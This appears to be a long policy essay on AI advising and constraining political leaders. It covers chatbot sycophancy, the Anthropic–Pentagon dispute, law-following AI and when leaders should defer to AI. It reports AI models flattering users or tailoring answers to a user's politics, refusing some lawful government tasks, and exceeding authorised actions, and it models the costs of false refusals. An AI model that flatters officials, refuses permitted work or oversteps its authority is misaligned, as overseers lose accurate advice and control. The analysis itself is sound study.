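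In a more independent check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. They found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time, which suggests that competition for users hasn't been steadily making the problem worse. Their own ordinary chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, was about as sycophantic as the average model. A typical model in early 2026 therefore still favoured the user's side, despite at least a year of public effort to stop this.

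Whoever sets up an AI for a leader can also undo much of the developer's work. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The gap grew to 59 points when they instructed the chatbot to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. A president's aide could add the same instruction to the office chatbot in a minute, and the president might never know.

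## Will governments accept AI that refuses some of their orders?

A constraint has to hold even when the person it limits wants it gone. A chatbot's honesty doesn't constrain a president if an aide can make it flatter the president by typing one instruction. Governments now encounter such limits when they buy AI, and in 2026 a dispute over two of them reached the American courts.

### Who can lift a limit

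Some limits are set in contracts, in which the supplier forbids certain uses and the government agrees. The two can later agree to lift a limit, or the government can end the contract and buy from another supplier. The software may not stop an official who breaks the contract, and a supplier that can't see how the government uses its product may never find out.

A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, even ones the contract allows. Users sometimes get around a refusal by rewording the request, but removing it reliably requires retraining the model. Usually only the developer can do that, though a government that has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) often can too. Some developers publish their models' weights.

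Legal limits apply whichever supplier the government picks. A legislature can repeal them and a court can strike them down. A president can do neither alone, though his lawyers may interpret the law so that the limit no longer applies. A department's internal policy is much weaker than a law, because the minister in charge can usually change it.

A contract therefore constrains a government only for as long as it needs that supplier.

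### The two uses that Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. They worked well together at first, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, began using special models called Claude Gov in March 2025. In July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

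The usage policy for the Department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

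In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include the Department's wording.

Things got worse that month when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation overseas. RedState reports that Anthropic submitted press articles identifying the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, which Donald Trump had reportedly discussed with Grok. The record in the California case doesn't show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company had no objection to the use.

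Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also mentioned that he could instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

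Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed designations under two laws, and the Department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

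The negotiations continued even then. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close here".

### The case for the Department

A company that can decide which lawful operations its software will support has some influence over military policy without answering to the public for it. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a war's funding or outlaw a weapon, but neither can remove Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier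 of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans (which he noted was illegal) and weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. The Department could still have reason to fight the limits, because people who agree on a rule can disagree about borderline cases. For example, if a ship's defence system uses AI to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor can react, the captain needs to know before an attack whether the supplier counts that as autonomous warfare. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits.

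The Department also had some reason to doubt that Claude would follow orders. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes refusals in the court record involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. It is harder for a commander to plan around a tool that might refuse halfway through a task than around one with fixed limits.

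However, part of the Department's original case no longer holds. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, but Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the models it has delivered, and can't see the Department's prompts. The government later conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

### The case for the company

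Anthropic's argument on weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Department that Claude couldn't yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He said Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law was out of date. Until recently, a government that lawfully held millions of people's records needed an enormous staff to read them all. AI can now read them, so a practice that was harmless when it was impractical could become mass surveillance without Congress changing the law. Limiting AI to "all lawful uses" therefore gives little protection where the law hasn't been updated.

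Amodei also accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. At the May hearing, the company's lawyer argued that a government can decline to buy a model it dislikes, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Anthropic objected to the government also trying to stop others from dealing with it.

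Better models would weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen its objection to surveillance. Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so it might keep them even if Claude became reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

Much of the disagreement about a veto depends on how easily the Department could replace Claude. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. If so, Anthropic's refusal could inconvenience him but couldn't prevent an operation, and his accusation was exaggerated. If one company's AI were far better than the rest, its refusal to sell would come much closer to a veto, and the democratic objection would be stronger. Anthropic can't fully answer that objection by saying it is only declining a sale.

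### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. The law before her defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and that it had denied the company a fair process. She noted that the Department remained free to choose its suppliers.

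On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Department of War in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulation. The majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but these made no difference under its reading of the law.

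Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. He concluded that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority pointed out that the Department had kept pursuing a deal through years of the company's advocacy. Lin had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the government's motive, partly because of what officials said at the time. Both rulings can stand because the judges were reviewing different measures.

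In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it. Otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. For now the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

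Even a complete victory wouldn't put Claude back in the Department. Michael said in June that the transition was about two-thirds done, according to MeriTalk. Outlook Business reports in *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* that the Department planned to finish by 30 September.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department is weak evidence that governments won't accept AI that refuses orders, because it was mostly about a company refusing a government's terms. Claude's own refusals played a smaller part. Lin found that the two limits on the Department's use were purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. One agency that did encounter refusals from the model, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to stop the refusals from obstructing its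 work, and nothing in the record before Lin suggests that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

The government also remained interested in Anthropic's technology after the quarrel. In April, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. A good enough product may persuade a government to work with a supplier again, though the supplier may have to give up some of its conditions.

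### What the other developers accepted

Unlike Anthropic, other model-makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI said its agreement protected much the same principles. The terms it published allowed use for all lawful purposes, but prohibited using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added that the Department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep its own safeguards running and involve employees with security clearances. Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

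That may be unfair to the safeguards, which outsiders can't inspect. But the wording on weapons gives the Department considerable control over its own limit. If only Department policy requires human control of a certain weapon, a secretary can change the policy, and the contract will then allow what it used to forbid. Anthropic wanted a limit that wouldn't change with policy.

A single developer's refusal is a weak constraint when there are several good suppliers. Suppose five companies make a suitable model and each has a 50% chance of refusing a particular demand. If they decide independently, all five will refuse only about 3% of the time. Even if each had an 80% chance of refusing, the government would find a willing supplier about two times in three. In practice the companies watch one another, and seeing a competitor punished or making a profit could make them more or less likely to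 refuse. A law that required the same limit of every supplier would avoid this problem.

### Orders that people refuse

Leaders have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. If the troops had kept lawmakers from voting, the Assembly couldn't have demanded an end to martial law.

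Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his commander had ordered him to enter the building and bring lawmakers out. Cho didn't do it, and told reinforcements to stop short of the bridge leading towards the Assembly. Many other soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. The 190 lawmakers who got inside voted unanimously against martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag lawmakers out. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively.

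It was enough for some of these officers to stall, because Yoon needed so many people at once. Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if 20 officers all obey it, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the order succeeds about 12% of the time. If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of them, only five people can still refuse, and the order succeeds 59% of the time. A government can therefore weaken this check by automating the jobs, without repealing a law or dismissing a judge.

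In *Law-Following AI* (2025), a Fordham Law Review article, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following" AI, designed to obey its user within the law and to refuse illegal actions even when the user orders them. They want AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. They would also have the law impose duties directly on the agents, much as it already does on nonhuman entities such as companies.

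According to O'Keefe and colleagues, language models can already read laws and reason about them in ordinary language, so programmers don't need to translate a few statutes into code, the approach earlier scholars imagined. An AI asked to cut the electricity to a parliament could work out that this was probably illegal even if no one had written a rule about parliaments and electricity.

Both sides of the Anthropic dispute could in principle support law-following AI. The Department asked for all lawful uses, and an AI that followed the law perfectly would provide exactly those. Someone who thinks Hegseth was right about Anthropic can therefore consistently want the Department's AI to refuse unlawful orders. But such an AI wouldn't necessarily refuse the surveillance that worried Amodei, since he thought some of it might be legal.

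### Which law, and who interprets it?

An AI that obeyed every country's laws would be useless to spy agencies, because espionage breaks the laws of the country where it happens. An American military AI presumably shouldn't obey Iran's censorship laws. Its designers would have to choose which laws count and how much weight to give minor ones. The proposal's focus on core constitutional and criminal law helps with this, but it doesn't protect people whose government has made persecution legal. An AI that followed that government's laws would carry out the persecution more effectively than a reluctant policeman would.

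Interpreting the law is probably the harder problem, since governments rarely describe their own orders as illegal. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. An AI that followed the government's lawyers would have helped officials delete presidential records from that day on. An AI that relied on its own reading of the law would be overruling the government on a constitutional question that the courts hadn't settled. Its designers could tell it to predict what the courts would decide, which is roughly what a careful lawyer does, but the crises in which refusal matters most tend to have no precedent.

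An AI that interprets the law will also refuse some lawful orders by mistake. Suppose one order in 1,000 is illegal, and the AI refuses 99% of illegal orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it will correctly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse 999. Officers who see about ten wrong refusals for every right one will soon want a way to turn the refusals off. A developer could have the AI refuse only flagrantly illegal orders, such as an order to arrest lawmakers to stop a vote, but the AI would then help with some subtler crimes.

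People also decide individually whether to refuse an order, while copies of one model have all had the same training. If a president persuades one copy that an order is legal, the same argument may well persuade the rest. But if the argument fails, he can't look for a more compliant copy, as he might look for a more compliant colonel.

The September ruling adds a legal difficulty because, on the majority's reading, a company that trains an AI to refuse illegal orders is also manipulating its function. To exclude the AI, a secretary of war would have to declare in writing that this was necessary for national security. It would be embarrassing to complain that the AI obeyed the law, but he could more easily complain that it might mistake a legal order for an illegal one.

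### What developers tell their models to refuse

Some developers already train their public models to refuse to help with coups. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is a model specification, a document on how an AI should behave. It absolutely forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to courts, elections or a free press, and acts openly.

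The constitution's reasoning is much like the argument from South Korea. Illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, so Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if Anthropic asks. The constitution goes further than law-following AI because it wants Claude to support checks on power even when the law doesn't require them. A minister could fairly object that nobody elected Anthropic to write the tests of legitimacy.

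OpenAI's Model Spec is less direct about coups. The September 2025 version rules out using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or persecution, undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes. Those principles would cover many steps in a seizure of power, such as tracking dissidents or rigging a vote, but a model would have to recognise the steps for what they were.

We can learn less from these documents about the AI that governments buy. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. According to Lin's order, Claude Gov has some of the commercial version's protections. Anthropic has trained it to follow human values and intentions, but its monitoring software can't block anything. The software can only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Claude Gov seems to have no published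 specification, so outsiders can't tell whether it would refuse to help a president stay in office after losing an election. OpenAI has also offered custom national security models, and it is similarly unclear how far they share the public models' refusals.

This gap is unfortunate because governments command armies, unlike a member of the public who asks a chatbot for help with a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a head of state could push for military AI that is loyal to him personally and justify it on grounds of national security. They want developers and governments to agree on rules against this before such systems are in wide use. A government might accept the rules more readily then, while it still depends on people who could refuse orders.

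In September 2026, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, Axios reported. He was rejecting calls to regulate AI, and wasn't discussing whether AI should ever refuse a president's orders. But if the president were the only guardrail, people would have no protection against a president who misused AI.

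## When is a leader right not to defer to AI?

A president who refuses to defer to AI might be right, though she might also be vain or afraid that it will outperform her. Long before AI existed, philosophers asked whether the people who know best should rule. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe firm rejection of this idea as the standard view in democratic theory.

### What makes you boss?

The case for obeying an expert AI would go roughly like this:

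1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. The AI is more reliable than the president at telling which ones are better.
3. Whoever is more reliable should have authority over everybody else.
4. So the AI should have authority over the president.

The political philosopher David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts the first two premises when the expert is a person, but rejects the third. He calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, a government may coerce people only on grounds that every reasonable person could accept, including those who are mistaken. Even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, citizens could reasonably doubt that an AI knows which policies are just,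 even if it does.

A public forecasting record makes some doubts about an AI unreasonable, but not all. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund discusses John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. ("Epistocracy" means rule by those who know best.) He grants that education helps people rule more wisely, but argues that educated people might also share biases that cancel out the benefit. Giving them more votes therefore wouldn't necessarily make a country better off. Likewise, an AI could forecast inflation very well and still have picked up a bias about immigration from its training data.

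Jason Brennan defends a form of epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016). Under his "competence principle", it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property by force, or to seriously damage their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. If he is right, a leader who guesses when a much more reliable method is easily available may be wronging her citizens. Brennan denies that his argument commits Estlund's fallacy, according to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He can argue that incompetent people should not have power without claiming that experts are entitled to it.

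But ruling out an incompetent way of making decisions doesn't mean the AI must decide. A president with a terrible record on epidemics could satisfy the principle by consulting an AI and taking its answer seriously, or by leaving the decision to a capable health agency.

Some philosophers think Estlund's objection is weaker than it looks. Quong argues in *The distribution of authority* (2010) that epistocracy involves no more authority than democracy does, so it shouldn't need a stronger justification. But he also gives a reason to presume that people should share political authority equally. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that the objection doesn't block every form of expert rule. If these critics are right, it might sometimes be legitimate to give an AI binding powers, but each power would still need its own justification.

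Estlund's objection hardly applies to advice. He thinks deferring to a medical expert makes good sense, but that a doctor's right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent. A president can therefore follow an AI's advice every day without giving it any authority, so his objection gives her no reason to ignore that advice.

The objection applies to an AI that gives binding orders or casts a deciding vote. It is harder to apply to an AI that merely refuses an order, because Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands, and an AI that won't help arrest lawmakers has not commanded anyone to do anything. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point about experts in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He wrote that a panel of economists that stops the majority from imposing a tariff is mostly preventing the majority from bossing consumers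 around.

Still, if a government can't operate without the AI, a refusal amounts to a veto, and it matters who set the limit. A limit passed by an elected legislature has as good a claim to obedience as other laws, while a limit chosen by a company does not. (A dictator gets little help from any of this, because he has no better answer than the AI to the question of what makes him boss.)

### Voting out a model

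If people should be able to remove whoever exercises power over them, it seems to follow that a model should never exercise power, because voters can't remove a model the way they can remove a president.

This argument would also count against deferring to judges and central bankers, whom voters in most countries can't remove directly either. Voters can elect a government that changes the central bank's mandate, just as they could elect one that switches the model off. Someone who can be removed must be responsible for the model and really able to replace it. This condition could fail if institutions came to depend on AI as heavily as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

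John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) gives an argument that doesn't depend on elections. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions, with or without human supervision. He argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to participate and to understand what is going on, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding.

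Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers know the system's purpose, but they can't find anything unless the software plots their route. A government could end up in a similar position. Officials would know that the AI was supposed to reduce hospital waiting times, but nobody could say why it had recommended closing a particular hospital.

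Danaher doubts that human review is enough to keep a leader accountable, even if she hears the AI's advice and then decides for herself. If nobody can interpret the system, a reviewer cannot assess its advice. If only specialists can interpret it, everyone else has to rely on them, which brings back rule by experts.

The second half of that dilemma seems less worrying than the first. Ministers already depend on economists whose models they couldn't rebuild, and voters still hold them responsible for the budget. Danaher accepts that this is how things work now but doesn't think it is worth preserving. But he doesn't want governments to give up algorithms, which could, for example, help an understaffed tax office catch evaders and might be less biased than officials.

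A leader can also keep the formal right to decide but never use it. Suppose every finance minister follows the same model on every question. Voters can sack the minister, but this achieves little because her successor will do the same things. The reply therefore works only if leaders sometimes depart from the advice, or would if they had good reason.

Voters also need to know that the AI is involved. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. But AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that when the organization requested his official prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. It is hard to see how using chatbots to think about his job could fall outside that function. Wildberger may well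 make every decision himself, but voters can't judge how he uses chatbots as minister if his ministry denies that he does.

### Where the forecast ends

A decision depends on what each option will lead to and on how much those consequences matter. An AI's forecasting record is evidence of skill at predicting consequences, but it does not give the AI any special authority to decide how much they matter.

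Suppose a prime minister is considering a tariff on imported steel. An AI with an excellent record forecasts only that the tariff will save 5,000 jobs in steel towns and cost consumers £1 billion a year, which is £200,000 a year for each job.

Whether the tariff is worth it is a value judgement. If the prime minister thinks each job is worth £250,000 a year to the country because the steelworks hold their towns together, she should impose the tariff. Her finance minister might value each job at £100,000 and oppose it. Both accept the forecast, and even a perfect prediction of steel employment would not show which of them is right.

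The forecast can still settle the matter. If the AI had predicted that the tariff would save only 2,000 jobs for the same £1 billion, each job would cost £500,000 a year, and both of them should drop the idea. If the prime minister went ahead because she was sure the tariff would save 20,000 jobs, she would be making a rival forecast and would need some reason to think hers was better. She couldn't defend herself by saying that values are for elected leaders to decide.

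A leader can also make a value judgement without noticing, through the question she asks. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that matched a simple formula. According to AlgorithmWatch, several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to "solve" trade deficits, though they warned that it was extremely simplistic. Nobody can prove that officials got it from a chatbot. But anyone who asks how to solve a trade deficit has already judged it to be a problem, and an accurate answer won't correct that judgement.

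Leaders should be especially wary of an AI's verdict on which policy the evidence favours overall. In one of AlgorithmWatch's small tests, a model had to give evidence-based replies to two German politicians' offices about regulating AI. The centre-left office got the answer that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the centre-right office got the answer that it favoured caution, both with medium confidence. The model may have been matching its answers to each office's politics. But the question was also a poor one to ask, because the answer depends partly on how much one minds powerful companies compared with costly rules. The offices would have done better to ask how many small firms a particular rule would force to close.

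An AI might also predict how voters would weigh steel jobs against higher prices, perhaps better than the prime minister could. The prediction would be useful, but she would still have to decide whether to do what most voters want.

### An accurate adviser can still mislead

An AI can choose which truths to mention, its owner can change its answers, and an intruder could tamper with it. The argument from these risks is short:

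1. Unconditional deference is safe only if the AI's advice will stay honest when somebody has a lot to gain from corrupting it.
2. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that it will.
3. So a good record doesn't justify unconditional deference.

Research on persuasion gives a leader reason to doubt that she would notice if something were wrong. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues judged that AI wrote messages about as persuasive as those written by humans. Newer systems are more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and skilled people try to change participants' minds about British policies in written conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours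 preparing. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved participants 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

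AI also persuaded people to donate money. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The participants were online volunteers, not presidents defending their own policies, and nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI. Knowing more about an issue helped them resist the AI only a little. Its lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for a president, who can sign an order before the effect fades.

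A leader who feels convinced after talking with an AI has learned little about whether it is right. She should judge it more by how accurate its past forecasts were than by how persuasively it argues, and have someone who wasn't in the conversation check its main claims.

Other faults are dangerous mainly when an AI can act as well as advise. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model sometimes does more than it is authorised to do. A minister would be right not to let it act on her behalf. But the finding is a weaker reason to ignore the model's forecasts, since a model that can only answer questions has fewer ways to exceed its authority.

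### How much suspicion is enough?

Suppose a president gets 30% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question wrong, and an AI gets 10% wrong, or all of them wrong if somebody has corrupted it. If every mistake does equal harm, she should follow the AI unless she thinks the chance of corruption is above about 22%, so vague unease about machines isn't enough reason to ignore it.

Someone who corrupts a leader's AI adviser will probably save the bad advice for a moment when it does the most harm. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time when it isn't corrupted, and the leader is wrong 30% of the time. An ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm, and a mistake caused by corrupted advice does 10. If the chance of corruption is p, the expected harm is 0.1 × (1 − p) + 10p if she follows the AI and 0.3 if she relies on her own judgement. She should ignore the AI if p is above about 2%.

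If the chance of corruption is 5%, the president would be right to rely on herself. If her staff could lower that chance to 1%, for example by comparing the AI's answer with those of unrelated models, she should follow the AI. Checking the advice is therefore often the right response to suspicion, and a president who suspects the AI but never has anyone check it is not being very careful.

This reasoning gives leaders the most freedom not to defer on questions such as whether to invade a country. Strategic advice is hard to score, corrupted advice could be disastrous, and much of the decision depends on values. A president can reasonably refuse to let an AI decide the question, though she should still hear the casualty forecast.

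None of these arguments justifies a finance minister who keeps overruling a well-tested oil price forecast, unless she has specific grounds to suspect tampering. If Brennan is right, the minister's stubbornness could be an injustice to the people harmed by her mistakes.

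## What arrangements would make leaders heed AI advice or keep to limits?

A president who values her freedom of action has good reason to oppose any arrangement that penalises her for ignoring AI or stops her from giving certain orders. Yet powerful people sometimes engage in what political theorists call self-binding, deliberately giving up their own discretion, though rarely out of humility.

### Why powerful people bind themselves

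The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning and well-informed government can do worse by choosing the best policy each time than by committing to a rule, because people anticipate its choices.

Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by one point for each point of inflation above that. The government measures harm as the square of inflation plus four times unemployment. If it promises zero inflation and people believe it, harm is 0 + 24 = 24. But once unions and employers have agreed wages on that basis, the government can reduce harm by allowing 2% inflation. Unemployment then drops to 4%, and harm falls to 4 + 16 = 20.

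The unions and employers anticipate this, so they expect 2% inflation from the start. Unemployment then stays at 6% and harm is 4 + 24 = 28. Delivering zero inflation anyway would make things worse, because unemployment would rise to 8% and harm to 32. The government therefore does better by giving the decision to somebody who will resist the temptation, since people will then believe the promise and harm will be 24.

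Many governments accepted some limits on their own power in the 1980s and 1990s by making their central banks independent. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment, though countries that dislike inflation may also be more likely to choose independence. Britain's Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates within days of winning the 1997 election. The government still set the inflation target and could overrule the Bank in extreme circumstances, but an order to do so lapses unless Parliament approves it.

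The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, was much less keen to be bound itself. In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the Fed publish a rule for setting interest rates, compare that rule with a standard formula and justify any departures. The Fed could still have set any rate it liked. Its chair, Janet Yellen, strongly opposed the bill, and the Senate never voted on it. Two years later the Fed began publishing comparisons between its interest rate and several formulas anyway, but it chose the formulas and Congress had no power to act on the results.

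The Fed had little to gain from the bill, because markets already believed its promises on inflation. Yellen also had a respectable argument that a simple formula would have kept interest rates too high after the financial crisis. The standard formula uses only inflation and slack in the economy, so officials can more easily defend departing from it than from a well-tested AI forecast that uses far more information.

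The US Congress made federal sentencing guidelines binding on judges from 1987. They became advisory in 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were using them to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. Judges still have to calculate the recommended range and explain departures from it, but the share of sentences within the range fell from about 70% to roughly half within a decade. Prosecutors had asked for many of the lower sentences. Crystal Yang, a legal scholar and economist, found in 2014 that sentencing differences between judges in the same courthouse had about doubled.

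These cases suggest that leaders bind themselves when they need other people to believe a promise. The limit lasts if others can see when leaders break it and somebody can penalize them for it. An AI that refuses certain orders could sometimes help make a promise believable. Suppose a health minister wants citizens to share their medical records so that an AI can track an outbreak, but people fear that the police will search the records. If the system refuses police searches without a court order, and the minister can't change that rule alone, more people may share their records.

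It is hard to see what a leader would gain by binding herself to an AI's forecasts. She might gain if lenders trusted her budget more as a result, but a president considering a war has no such incentive.

### Making advice easier to take

Letting people change an algorithm's answers slightly may be the easiest way to get them to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict students' scores on a maths test and offered them a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts exactly, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

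The size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment, 47% of participants used the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to 5 percentiles and 68% when they could change them by up to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't add more than 2 percentiles to the error, so allowing it risks little accuracy and gets many more people to use a better forecast.

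A finance ministry could copy this limit by letting the minister move an AI's $70 oil price forecast by up to $2. But the experimenters could enforce their limit, while a minister who wants to move the forecast by $20 can probably change the rule. Also, many of a leader's most important decisions, such as whether to invade a country, can't be adjusted by small amounts.

Another measure is to have the leader write down her own judgement before she sees the AI's. This first estimate is needed to calculate how much weight she gave the advice and to tell later whether she would have done better alone. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including this one. Together these reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, though people liked them less than simpler designs.

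Having leaders write down their own estimate before they see the AI's helps keep them from deferring too much, but it could also make them more likely to defer too little, because people may defend what they have already written. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who gave their own diagnosis first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's first, though the difference could be due to chance. A leader's first estimate should probably stay sealed until the outcome is known, so that she can abandon it without embarrassment. The AI shouldn't see it either, since it might then skew its advice to agree with her.

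### Publishing records and explaining overrides

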